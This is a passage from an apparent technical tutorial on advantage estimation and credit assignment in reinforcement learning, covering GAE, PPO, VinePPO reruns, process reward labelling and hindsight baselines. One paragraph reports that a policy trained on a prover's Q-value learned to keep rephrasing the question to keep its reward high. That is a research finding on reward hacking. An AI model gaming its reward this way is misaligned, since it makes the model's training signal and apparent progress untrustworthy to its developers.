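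The courier's routes do not affect which conditions come next, but in most tasks a new policy also leads to different states, which makes the lemma harder to use. The lemma averages over the states the new policy will visit, while the agent has data from the states its old policy visits. Kakade and Langford point out that an agent may find only small advantages in the states it knows, while an optimal policy would spend its time in states with large advantages.

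Their remedy is to start runs from a wide spread of states, so the agent also gathers data in places its policy would rarely reach. This assumes the designer can choose where runs begin.

A second danger is that switching completely to a new policy can make the agent worse, unless the new policy chooses better actions in every state. Kakade and Langford therefore change the policy a little at a time. Let 𝔸 be the average advantage of a proposed policy's actions in the states the current policy visits from those starting points, and suppose 𝔸 is positive. At each step, the agent follows the proposed policy with a small probability α and its old policy otherwise. For small α the visited states hardly change, so the gain is roughly proportional to α𝔸, while the possible loss from visiting different states grows with α². Kakade and Langford scale all values by 1 − γ so that they lie between 0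 and the maximum reward R. On that scale, they prove that α = (1 − γ)𝔸 / 4R improves the average value of the starting states by at least 𝔸² / 8R. The guarantee requires a good estimate of 𝔸, and the steps it permits can be very small. But several widely used algorithms, including PPO, described below, build on the principle of estimating advantages and then making a limited change to the policy.

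### Better than what?

Calling the advantage "skill" can mislead, because it compares an action with what the same policy does on average. An expert who always makes the best choice has an advantage of zero on every run, because that choice is also the expert's usual one.

An action can have a high advantage because the agent's usual choice is poor. Suppose that in easy conditions a third route always gives a reward of 2, and the courier takes it nine times in ten and the risky route otherwise. Then V = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6, and the risky route has an advantage of +5.4, even though the safe route, which the courier never tries, would have given a reward of 10.

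An action can also have a negative advantage because the agent usually follows it with a poor choice. Suppose the courier decides each morning whether to hire a van or use a bicycle, choosing each half the time. The bicycle earns 10. After the cost of hire, the van earns 30 on the motorway or 5 on the back streets, but the courier remembers the motorway only one time in ten. The van therefore earns 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 on average. V is 8.75, so hiring the van has an advantage of 7.5 − 8.75 = −1.25, even though the best plan starts with it.

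Advantages under an optimal policy avoid both problems. Write V* and Q* for the values when the agent makes the best choice at every later step, and A* = Q* − V*. This is Baird's version without the division by the time step. A* is zero for a best action and negative for any other, and its size is what the mistake costs if the agent plays perfectly from then on. Hiring the van has A* = 0, and taking the bicycle has A* = 10 − 30 = −20. The return still decomposes in the same way, but the skill term is now a total of mistakes. For the day in the table, V* is 10 + 7 + 7 = 24, the courier's one wrong route costs 2, and luck costs 12 as before, which again leaves 10. (The luck is the same only because, in this example, easy conditions are worth 6 more than hard ones under both policies. In general B also depends on the policy.)

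A* assumes perfect play afterwards, so it is the wrong measure of a decision for someone who will not play perfectly. As long as the courier mostly forgets the motorway, hiring the van loses money. The policy gradient uses the advantage under the current policy because the gradient measures how expected return changes with a small change to that policy. Once the courier takes the motorway more than one time in five, the van earns over 10 on average and its advantage turns positive. But by then the courier may have stopped hiring vans, and so have no chance to learn about the motorway. A* is also harder to obtain, since an agent that knew it would already know the best action everywhere.

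### Luck depends on what the agent can see

Suppose that traffic on the risky route is already clear or jammed when the courier sets out, and that one courier hears the traffic report while another does not. Both face a single delivery in easy conditions, choose each route half the time whatever the report says, take the risky route on a clear day and earn 20. For the courier without the report, the decomposition is

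20 = 9 − 1 + 12

so this was a poor choice followed by very good luck. For the courier with the report, V on a clear day is the average of 20 and 10, and

20 = 15 + 5 + 0

This was a good choice that involved no luck. The street, route and pay are the same in both accounts, and only what the courier knew is different.

Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the decomposition to this kind of problem, in which the agent does not see the full state. They replace the state with the history h, the record of everything the agent has observed, done and received so far. V(h) and Q(h, a) are the expected returns given that history, the advantage is again Q − V, and the luck term becomes

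B = r + γV(h′) − Q(h, a)

where h′ is the history after the next reward and observation. B averages to zero over what the agent could have observed next, given what it knew when it acted.

So the luck term includes discoveries as well as chance events. A face-down card is already fixed, but turning it over changes the expected return, and that change counts as luck for anyone who could not see the card. B can therefore be nonzero even in a fully deterministic world if the agent has a limited view. The advantage, too, measures an action relative to the information the agent had. That seems fair for judging a decision, but it can't show that the agent should have checked the traffic report unless checking it was one of the actions.

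Limited information also complicates the causal reading. Pan and colleagues restricted their 2021 argument to fully observable environments, where no hidden factor can influence both the action and the return. If the informed courier takes the risky route mostly on clear days, someone who analyses the records without knowing about the traffic report will overestimate how good that route is for a courier who chooses without the report.

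### The TD error and the first step of luck

Pan and colleagues show with a small example that an agent can't learn advantages the way it learns state values, by using its estimate for the next step to improve its estimate for the present one. In the example, an agent chooses between two states and receives no immediate reward. Each state offers only one action, which gives a reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. Because there is only one action, the advantage in each state is zero. When the agent looks one step ahead from its first choice, it therefore finds zero reward and zero advantage either way, and can't tell that the choice matters. The state values do differ, which is why the usual estimates of the advantage are built on V.

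The simplest of these is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

In practice V comes from a critic, a learned estimate. If the critic is exact, the algebra above gives

δₜ = Aₜ + Bₜ

The average of δₜ over what can follow the action then equals the advantage, but a single δₜ still includes one step of luck. In the courier's original problem, with one delivery a day, there is no next state, so δ is just G − V and the lucky win still scores +11. A perfect critic removes only the luck that comes after the next state, because it replaces the rewards that actually followed with their expected value. This replacement is called bootstrapping.

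The opposite approach is to use all the rewards that followed. Subtracting V from the sampled return gives

Gₜ − V(sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + γ²δₜ₊₂ + …

by the same telescoping sum as before. With an exact critic, this contains the advantage and luck of the present step and of every later one. All of it except Aₜ is noise when judging the action at step t, including the advantages of later actions.

Between these extremes are the k-step estimates, which use k actual rewards and then the critic:

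rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹δₜ₊ₖ₋₁

A three-step estimate, for example, contains three luck terms and the advantages of two later actions along with the one the agent wants.

### Generalized advantage estimation

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, avoid having to choose a single k by averaging all the k-step estimates. Their method, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), gives the one-step estimate a weight of 1 − λ, the two-step estimate (1 − λ)λ, the three-step estimate (1 − λ)λ², and so on, for some λ between 0 and 1. The average simplifies. The TD error from l steps later appears in every estimate longer than l steps, and the weights of those estimates add up to λˡ. So

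Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

where the hat marks an estimate. Schulman and colleagues note that the formula itself was not new, and cite a 1998 paper by Kimura and Kobayashi. Their contribution was a more general analysis of it, and a demonstration that it worked with large neural networks.

With an exact critic, each δ can again be split in two:

Âₜ = Aₜ + Bₜ + γλ(Aₜ₊₁ + Bₜ₊₁) + (γλ)²(Aₜ₊₂ + Bₜ₊₂) + …

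The parameter λ controls how quickly the later terms fade, but Bₜ has a weight of 1 at every setting. GAE can therefore reduce the noise from later events and decisions, but not the noise from luck at step t itself.

For the first delivery of the courier's day, the TD errors from the table are +4, −12 and −3, and the true advantage is +1:

| λ | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | +4 |
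| 0.95 | 4 − 0.95 × 12 − 0.9025 × 3 | −10.1 |
| 1 | 4 − 12 − 3 | −11 |

With λ = 0, the estimate has the right sign but is too high, because the conditions for the second delivery turned out to be easy. The estimates from the other two settings also include what happened later, which was mostly bad luck on the risky route, so they make the first choice look like a serious mistake when it was the right one.

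Over many days with the same start and first choice, all three estimates average exactly +1. Their standard deviations are 3 for λ = 0, 8.4 for λ = 0.95 and 8.9 for λ = 1. Over three steps, λ = 0.95 gives nearly the same result as λ = 1 because the weights have hardly begun to fall. The difference is much larger over long trajectories. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a TD error 14 steps later counts about half as much as the present one, and one 100 steps later counts less than 1% as much.

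On these figures λ = 0 is clearly best, and it always has the least noise when the critic is exact, because later TD errors then average to zero whatever the agent did at step t and add only noise to the estimate. But a learned critic has errors. If it overrates the state an action leads to, the TD error will overrate that action every time, and more data will not average away this bias. Longer estimates rely more on actual rewards, and a critic error k steps ahead counts only γᵏ as much. With λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, and the earlier proof shows that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged even if it is wrong. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise because it can make an agent settle on a poor policy however many samples it has, while noise increases the number of samples it needs.

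The discount factor γ also reduces noise, by shrinking later rewards. Schulman and colleagues take the undiscounted total as the real goal and treat γ as a second parameter of the estimator. A γ below 1 then introduces bias even if the critic is exact, because it understates the delayed effects of an action, whereas a λ below 1 introduces bias only if the critic is wrong. They suggest this difference explains why the best λ in their experiments was lower than the best γ.

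### The locomotion experiments

In 2015, researchers did not yet know whether policy gradients could control complicated simulated bodies. Schulman and colleagues tested GAE on the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, then on a two-legged and a four-legged robot in a 3D physics simulator. A neural network with three hidden layers mapped the robot's joint positions and velocities directly to torques, and a second network of the same shape was the critic. They used TRPO for every policy update and varied only γ and λ.

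On the cart and pole, learning was fastest with λ between 0.92 and 0.98 when γ was 0.99, averaged over 21 runs. The two-legged robot did best with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99, averaged over nine runs. After 1,000 rounds of training, it had learned to run fast and stably, using simulated experience equal to 5.8 days of real time.

The other tasks took more computing, so the comparison was narrower, with five runs for each setting and γ fixed at 0.995. The four-legged robot learned to walk best with λ = 0.96, ahead of λ = 0 and a simpler baseline that depended only on the time step. When the two-legged robot had to get up from lying on its back, the critic always helped, but λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well.

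With γ = 0.995 and λ = 0.96, the weights in the GAE sum fade over roughly 1 / (1 − γλ), or 22, steps. Each simulator step lasted a hundredth of a second, so the advantage estimate for each torque relied mainly on rewards from the next fifth of a second, and the critic estimated the rest. With the discount factor alone, the weights would have faded over about two seconds.

Schulman and colleagues found that λ = 0 caused too much bias and poor performance, which suggests that their critics were far from exact. They note that others had made one-step estimates work at around the same time, though on problems with fewer dimensions. All these results come from simulated bodies and one policy update method, with five to 21 runs per setting, so the best ranges of λ are a guide only for similar tasks.

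In each round they updated the policy before refitting the critic, which avoided the error, described earlier, of subtracting a baseline from the same returns it was fitted to.

### How PPO uses the estimates

TRPO and its successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), both turn advantage estimates into limited changes to the policy. For each recorded step, let ρ be the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. TRPO increases the average of ρÂ while limiting the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. PPO, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2017, replaces that limit with a simpler device. It maximises the average of

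min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

where "clip" means that a ratio outside the range is moved to its nearest end, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. If an action's estimated advantage is positive, raising its probability improves the objective until ρ reaches 1.2, and then stops helping. If the estimate is negative, the same happens in the other direction at 0.8.

Suppose the courier trains with PPO, and the first delivery in the table is the only one in the batch with easy conditions and that many deliveries left. With λ = 0, the estimate is +4, so raising the probability of the safe route from 0.5 to 0.6 improves PPO's objective. With λ = 0.95, the estimate is −10.1, so lowering the probability to 0.4 improves it instead. Clipping limits how far one misleading estimate can move the policy, but it can't correct the direction. Correcting the direction requires estimates from many days,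 so that the luck averages out.

PPO implementations commonly set λ to 0.95, within the range of 0.9 to 0.99 that Schulman and colleagues found best in most of their experiments. When a language model writes a long answer and receives one reward at the end, λ affects how much that reward directly influences the estimates for early tokens. With γ = λ = 1, the estimate for every token is the final reward minus the critic's value for the text before it. With λ lowered to 0.95, the final reward has almost no direct influence on tokens a few hundred places earlier, so their advantage estimates depend almost entirely on the critic.

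Direct advantage estimation, by Pan and colleagues, is an alternative to GAE for getting advantages from recorded runs. It trains a network to output an advantage for each action, with the constraint that the advantages in each state average to zero under the policy. Among all functions that meet this constraint, the true advantage leaves the least variance when its discounted sum is subtracted from the return, so the network can learn by minimising this variance. In their tests with PPO, the method did better than GAE in most of the environments, which included simplified and full Atari games. The variance that remains even with a perfect fit comes from luck, and their later work adds a second network to learn this luck as well.

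## Running the future again from the decision point

Every estimate so far has used a single outcome of the action, so it includes the luck of that step. An agent that can return to the state before the action can collect more outcomes. To estimate V(s), it follows its policy from that state to the end many times and averages the returns. To estimate Q(s, a), it does the same but starts each run with the action in question. Subtracting the first average from the second estimates the advantage without a critic. Averages over random runs like these are called Monte Carlo estimates.

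Each run has to draw its chance events again. If the courier could return only to a moment after a jam had formed on the risky route, every rerun would meet the same jam. In general, reruns must start from the decision itself to estimate A alone, because reruns from the next state leave the luck term B in the estimate.

Averaging repeated runs does not remove luck if they all start with the same random numbers. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), a method that tries new actions from saved states of simulated robots and Atari games, restores the random number generator along with everything else, so every branch that repeats the original action starts with the original luck. Shared random numbers do help when comparing actions. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO, 2015) recommends using the same random sequence for each action. Two risky routes would then face the same traffic, and the difference between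 them would be less noisy. To average out the traffic itself, the agent would have to repeat the comparison with many different sequences.

### How many runs it takes

If one return has variance σ², the average of n independent returns has a standard error of σ/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. On an easy day the courier's risky route has a variance of 96, and it averages 2 points less than the safe route, which always pays 10. That deficit is two standard errors wide when

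2 = 2 × √(96/n), so n = 96

The comparison picks the right route about 97% of the time with 96 runs, but only 73% of the time with nine. On a hard day the gap is also 2 points, but the variance is only 24, so 24 runs are enough.

Estimating V(s) by rerunning the whole decision takes more runs. Those runs have a variance of 49, and the risky route is only 1 point below V, so the courier would need 4 × (96 + 49) = 580 runs from each starting point. Running each route separately and weighting the averages by the policy's known probabilities brings the requirement back to 96 runs of the risky route.

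For the courier, reruns are no more efficient than ordinary experience, because the 190 easy days needed with V as the baseline already include about 95 trips on the risky route. Easy days recur, but a language model in the middle of a long proof will probably never reach exactly the same text again. Unless the model is deliberately restarted from that text, there will be only one outcome to learn from.

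### Getting back to an earlier state

Running the future again from a decision point requires an environment that can be reset to an arbitrary state, usually a simulator. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* described a version called "vine", which picks states along ordinary trajectories and runs several short branches from each. This takes far more simulator calls than following single trajectories.

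Text generation meets the first requirement easily. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, so feeding both back into the model restores it. Because B is zero when a model writes without outside input, the reruns average out the model's own later word choices.

An agent that uses software tools has more to restore, including files, running programs and databases. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) explains that if a system copies only the database, a running Python program keeps outdated information about it, and if it copies only the program, database changes made in one branch leak into the others. *Planarian* (2026) can restore both local and remote state, but its rollback deliberately lets the agent remember failed attempts. This helps the agent recover from an error, but a rerun with that knowledge starts from a different state and so estimates a different value.

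Copying is getting faster and taking less memory. *DeltaBox* (2026) returns to a saved point in milliseconds if a copy is still in memory, and *BunshinRL* (2026) needs about 0.5 GB of extra memory per workspace copy, half as much as the established tool CRIU. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) applies the idea to programming agents. It restores a software repository, runs alternative actions, and compares the results to score selected decisions in the original run. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) assumes that snapshots are faithful and treats as chance anything the sandbox does not reproduce exactly, such as network responses.

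### VinePPO

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, replaced PPO's critic with reruns when training language models to solve mathematics problems. The procedure is as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. A solution earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
2. A program splits each solution into steps, mostly at line breaks or punctuation.
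3. From the start of each step, the model writes nine new continuations. The share that reach the correct answer is the estimated value of that point.
4. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step receives that number. For the last step, the actual reward takes the place of the value after it.
5. PPO updates the model on the original solutions only. The continuations serve to estimate values and play no other part.

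The expected gradient is correct with any number of continuations, even one, and more of them only reduce the noise.

In one example, a model had to find g(4), given f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. It set out to calculate f(4), but it needed the x for which f(x) = 4. That step received an advantage of −0.6. The later steps followed the wrong plan but did not lower the expected reward any further, so they received 0. A method that scores whole answers would have penalised them as much as the mistaken step.

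Another example is less convincing. While adding two fractions, the model wrote two routine, correct steps, which received advantage estimates of −0.3 and then +0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues remark that neither step is meaningfully wrong or insightful, though both appear to change the chance of success. If the example used the default nine continuations, noise may explain these values. Near a success rate of 0.5, the difference between two such success-rate estimates has a standard error of about 0.24. The two steps also share the estimate for the point between them, so if that estimate were too low by chance, the earlier step would look harmful and the later one helpful.

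To measure the accuracy of PPO's critic, Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 continuations from each step and treated their average result as the true value. For a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, the critic's estimates came within 0.05 of the true value at most 65% of the time. VinePPO's estimates, each an average of nine continuations, did so 70–90% of the time. Nine continuations can be this accurate only because most points in a solution lead almost surely to success or failure. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the closest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, which both miss by more than 0.05.

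They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether each method rated the best one highest. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the critic did little better for most of training. VinePPO identified the best step with high accuracy throughout. Yet the critic scored well on a standard measure, explaining 70–90% of the variance in its targets. A critic can probably achieve that by telling easy problems from hard ones, which does not help it choose between steps in the same problem. Baird had seen the same difficulty in 1993, when large differences between states obscured small differences between actions.

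VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO with both models and on both sets of problems, and the gap was wider on MATH than on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. Each update took longer, but VinePPO needed fewer of them to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH:

| Model | PPO, seconds per update | VinePPO, seconds per update | Reduction in updates | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
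| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The figures for the larger model are consistent. For the smaller model, a ninth as many updates, each taking 4.75 times as long, would cut training time by a factor of about 1.9, so the average update times don't explain the reported factor of 3.0. VinePPO also saves memory because it doesn't need a critic, which takes up 112 GB during training for the 7B model. On the smaller model, training with nine continuations reached higher accuracy than with three or one, and did so sooner despite the slower updates.

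Kazemnejad and colleagues present the comparison as isolating the effect of better value estimates, but the two methods also use the values differently. Their PPO worked best with λ = 1, so each token's score included the effects of every later choice. VinePPO scores a step by the change in value across that step. PPO could do the same with λ = 0, but then the critic's errors would bias the updates. Part of the gain may therefore come from scoring over a shorter span, which adds little bias when the values are accurate.

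### Cheaper reruns

Solutions in these experiments were limited to 1,024 tokens. The computation needed rises quickly with length, because a longer solution has more points to start from and each continuation takes longer to generate. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) found that reruns along a single chain took too much computation for long reasoning. It cuts the text into segments of equal length and arranges the samples as a tree, so that one continuation can be used in several estimates. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) reports that early tokens need impractically many reruns before even the sign of their advantage is reliable, and that with too few reruns, scoring each step works worse than scoring the whole answer. It therefore reruns from only one intermediate point.

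Other methods avoid extra runs of the language model. In *ProAct* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model took three to six seconds to choose each move in a game, so *ProAct* uses a player that moves at random to finish the games instead. In the puzzle game 2048, the random player can complete more than 1,000 runs in under three seconds. The average result of these runs has little noise, but it measures how good a position is for a random player. *Hista and Numca* (2026) reuses solutions the model has already written, averaging the rewards of those that share the same intermediate numerical results. *TPPO* (2026) goes back to the critic and tries to train it better without extra runs.

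None of these has become the usual choice. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most training methods for language models still compute advantages from complete answers and give every token in an answer the same signal.

### Labelling the steps of a solution

Researchers can also use these reruns to judge past decisions. *Thought Anchors* (2025) ran two reasoning models 100 times from each sentence of their solutions to find which sentences changed the later answers. Sentences used for planning or dealing with uncertainty had more influence than those used for calculating or recalling facts.

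*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used reruns to label individual steps as good or bad, in order to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, without paying people for labels. A language model called the completer finished each partial solution eight times. A step's soft label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning with the reward model's step scores raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when a reward model scored only whole solutions.

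Wang and colleagues checked the labels against 160 steps they had marked by hand. With four completions by a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. More completions made them less accurate, because more flawed steps were labeled good. If the completer can still reach the answer one time in ten after a mistake, the mistake is labeled good 34% of the time with four completions, 57% with eight, and 97% with 32. By the same rule, with eight trips, the courier's risky route on an easy day would be labeled a good choice 98% of the time. The soft label avoids this problem because extra completions bring it closer to the true chance of success.

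Hard labels allow a faster search for the first mistake. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes an earlier method, OmegaPRM, that uses binary search on a failed solution. If completions from the middle can still succeed, the search moves to the second half. Otherwise it moves to the first half. A solution of 32 steps then needs about five checks instead of 32. But the search can miss a mistake if the completer recovers from it.

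### Good labels for flawed steps

Suppose a solution contains an arithmetic slip, and the completer corrects it in six of eight continuations. The hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.75. The soft label may accurately estimate the chance of success from that point, but the step is still wrong. Conversely, a correct step in a hard problem gets a label of 0 if the completer can't finish the problem from there. Sampling more completions won't fix these errors, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) attributes to the label's dependence on what the completer does later.

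Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team measured the consequences in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained process reward models on labels from three sources and tested them in two ways. In the first test, the models had to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. The score, F1, combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones. In the second, the models had to choose the best of eight solutions, and only the final answer counted.

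| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Choosing the best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another language model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The rerun labels were the worst for finding errors, even with over three times as much data as the human labels, but slightly the best for picking answers. Picking answers is a weak test of how well a model judges steps, because a correct answer gets full credit even if its reasoning is faulty. A majority vote among the eight solutions did better than all three, at 66.2%.

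The weakness depended on the difficulty of the problems. On GSM8K, the model trained on rerun labels scored 74.0, against 68.2 for the model trained on human labels. On the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, it scored 19.8 against 44.3, and it recognised only 54.4% of flawless solutions as flawless, against 86.3%. This would be expected if the completer often failed to finish hard problems from correct steps, though differences in the training data may also have contributed.

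*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that steps labelled good despite very few successful completions behave in training like mislabelled bad steps. But when Zhang and colleagues required more of the eight completions to succeed before labelling a step good, their results got worse, presumably because the stricter rule rejected too many correct steps in hard problems. They got better results by keeping only the solutions in which the reruns and a language model's judgement agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the data remained, and a model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the language model's labels.

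Whether to give a bad label to a mistake that the policy usually corrects later depends on what the label is for. Such a mistake barely lowers the current policy's expected return, so its advantage is close to zero and a policy gradient does little to discourage it. A label meant for someone checking a proof should still mark the mistake, because that person needs to know it is there.

### Choosing who finishes the solution

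Since the label depends on the policy that finishes the solution, a designer can choose that policy to suit the purpose. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) score a step by how much it changes the chance of success under a separate policy, called the prover, rather than by whether the step is mathematically correct. This score is the prover's advantage, written here as Aᵖʳᵒᵛᵉʳ(s, a). A network called a process advantage verifier learns to predict it from reruns.

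They use the change in success rate because a *Math-Shepherd*-style soft label is a Q-value, which mixes the quality of a step with how promising the position already was. In one of their examples, a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 gets a higher Q-value than one that raises it by 0.20, because it starts from a better position.

A separate prover is necessary because the policy gradient already uses the policy's own advantage, so adding it again as a reward provides no new information. A very weak prover fails whatever the step, and a very strong one succeeds whatever the step, so neither can tell good steps from bad. One way to adjust the strength is to let the prover make K attempts and keep a correct one if there is any. If the original policy succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose a bad step lowers p from 0.3 to 0.1:

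| Attempts K | Success before the step | Success after the step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | −0.42 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | −0.03 |

With four attempts, the mistake stands out twice as clearly as with one, and with 32 it almost disappears. Setlur and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a prover helps more if its scores vary widely across the steps the policy tends to take, as long as those scores don't conflict too strongly with the policy's own advantages. In their experiments, four attempts also worked best when the scores guided a search for solutions to MATH problems. With Google's Gemma models, this search was over 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and picking the one a whole-answer reward model rated highest.

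The choice of score matters even more in reinforcement learning, because the policy learns to exploit it. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by a strong prover's Q-value, the policy learned to keep rephrasing the question, since the prover could still solve the problem after each rephrasing and the reward stayed high. The advantage of a rephrasing is zero, because it leaves the prover's chance of success unchanged. Adding advantages to the outcome reward made models with 2 and 9 billion parameters over 7% more accurate than training on outcome rewards alone, and the 2-billion model reached the accuracy of outcome-only training about six times faster. The best prover for both was the original 2-billion-parameter model, although the policies in training overtook it within a few updates.

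## Subtracting the chance event itself

Reruns average out luck, but they take many extra runs and need an environment that can return to an earlier state. A record of the chance events allows a correction with fewer runs. Suppose the courier hears every evening whether the risky route was clear or jammed that day, even after taking the safe route. The courier can then compare the day's pay with the expected pay for a day with that traffic, instead of that for any easy day.

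V(s, z) is the expected return from state s when the outside event is z. On an easy day with clear traffic, the risky route pays 20 and the safe route pays 10, so V(easy, clear) = 15. With a jam, the risky route pays 0 and the safe route pays 10, so V(easy, jammed) = 5. On a hard day, the values are 6 with clear traffic and 1 with a jam. Subtracting V(s, z) instead of V(s) from the pay lowers the variance of the score, over all days, from 31 to 16.

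### The independence condition

The courier did not know z when choosing a route, so this baseline uses information from after the decision. It still leaves the expected gradient unchanged if z is independent of the action given the state, so that P(z | s, a) = P(z | s). The probability of z can then move outside the sum over actions:

E[ b(s, z) ∇log π(a | s) ] = Σ_z P(z | s) b(s, z) Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = 0

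The inner sum is zero for the same reason as before: the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1. If z does depend on the action, the calculation leaves a remainder:

Σₐ ∇π(a | s) E[ b(s, z) | s, a ]

The last factor is the average baseline after action a. When that average differs between actions, the remainder is usually not zero, which biases the gradient.

Traffic does not depend on the courier's route, so the condition holds. On an easy day the update is now +2.5 if the traffic was clear and −2.5 if it was jammed, whichever route the courier took. The average is 0.4 × 2.5 − 0.6 × 2.5 = −0.5, as it should be. That average is two standard errors from zero after 96 easy days instead of about 190.

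### Tasks driven by outside inputs

*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) proved this result for tasks in which an outside process, such as the weather or the arrival of customers, affects outcomes but does not react to the agent. The baseline depends on the whole future sequence of inputs. The policy does not use that sequence, so the agent can still act in the real world, where the future is unknown.

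One of their examples is a program that assigns incoming computing jobs to one of two servers. Its input is the length of each queue, and it loses reward for every job that is waiting or running. The best policy is to choose the shorter queue. But jobs arrive at random, and a few are enormous. If a burst of large jobs follows a good assignment, the return falls far below the state value, and a quiet spell can make a bad assignment look good. Compared with a state baseline, the input-dependent baseline made the variance of the gradient 50 times lower and increased the trained program's reward in tests by 33%.

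A baseline that depends on a long input sequence is hard to learn. Mao and colleagues first tried a network designed for sequences, but it did not significantly improve on the standard baseline, so they repeated inputs instead. A simulator can replay the same job arrivals many times while the policy makes different choices, and the returns from those runs can be used to estimate the expected return for that sequence. In the simplest version, they trained on ten fixed sequences with a separate value network for each. In a more flexible version, one general network adapts to each new sequence after a few runs. They adapt it on half of the runs and apply it to the other half, then swap the halves, so that no run's return affects its own baseline.

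Mao and colleagues tested both versions on simulated robots with added disturbances: a two-legged walker in gusty wind, a running robot on floating tiles, and an arm that follows a randomly moving target. On input sequences not used in training, the new baselines raised reward over TRPO with a state baseline, by amounts ranging from 25% to a factor of three. The version that adapts to new sequences did best in the end. They leave open how to learn such a baseline efficiently when the inputs can't be repeated.

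### Records that reveal the action

Now suppose the courier finds out about the traffic only by taking the risky route. Each day's record is "clear" or "jammed" after the risky route and blank after the safe one, so the record depends on the route even though the traffic still doesn't. On an easy day, the expected pay given the record is 20 for "clear", 0 for "jammed" and 10 for a blank. These are the amounts the courier received, so every score is zero and the courier learns nothing.

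The courier can fix this by subtracting 15 or 5 after the risky route, depending on the traffic, and the ordinary V = 9 after the safe route. Since 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 5 = 9, the average baseline is the same after either route, and the remainder in the proof is zero. Full independence is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

If the record contains only a little information about the action, the baseline subtracts only part of the action's effect. The estimate then understates how much the action mattered, and more data does not correct this error.

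### Learning which events to use

Designers often know which events lie outside an agent's control, but Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents to identify these events themselves. In their example, Alice joins a football game with strangers and plays badly, but wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. Before the game, Alice could only assume that Megan was average, so a state baseline gives Alice's mistakes credit for the win. Because Megan's skill does not depend on how Alice played, a baseline may take it into account afterwards, and Alice's actions then get almost no credit.

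Their method adds three networks to the policy:

- A hindsight network reads the whole run and produces a summary Φ.
- A value network predicts the return from the state and Φ, and its prediction is the baseline.
- A classifier tries to guess the action from the state and Φ.

Training rewards a summary Φ that helps predict the return and penalises one that helps the classifier predict the action. If the classifier can predict the action no better than the policy's own probabilities do, Φ contains no information about the action and the baseline is valid.

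Mesnard and colleagues also give a correction for summaries that reveal something about the action. It multiplies the baseline by π(a | s) / P(a | s, Φ), the ratio of the action's probability before seeing the summary to its probability after. But this ratio adds noise, and the formula requires that Φ never rule out an action the policy might have taken. The courier's record with blanks violates this requirement, because "clear" rules out the safe route.

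In one test, the agent saw a number from −10 to 10 and had to choose the same number. The reward was minus the squared error, plus random noise. The agent then received feedback that depended on the number, its choice and the noise. As Mesnard and colleagues increased the noise, an ordinary policy gradient did much worse, while their method was generally unaffected. But with almost no noise, their method lost some performance, because the summary still revealed a little about the action and the agent attributed some of its own results to chance. When they weakened the penalty for revealing the action, the summary revealed more and performance collapsed.

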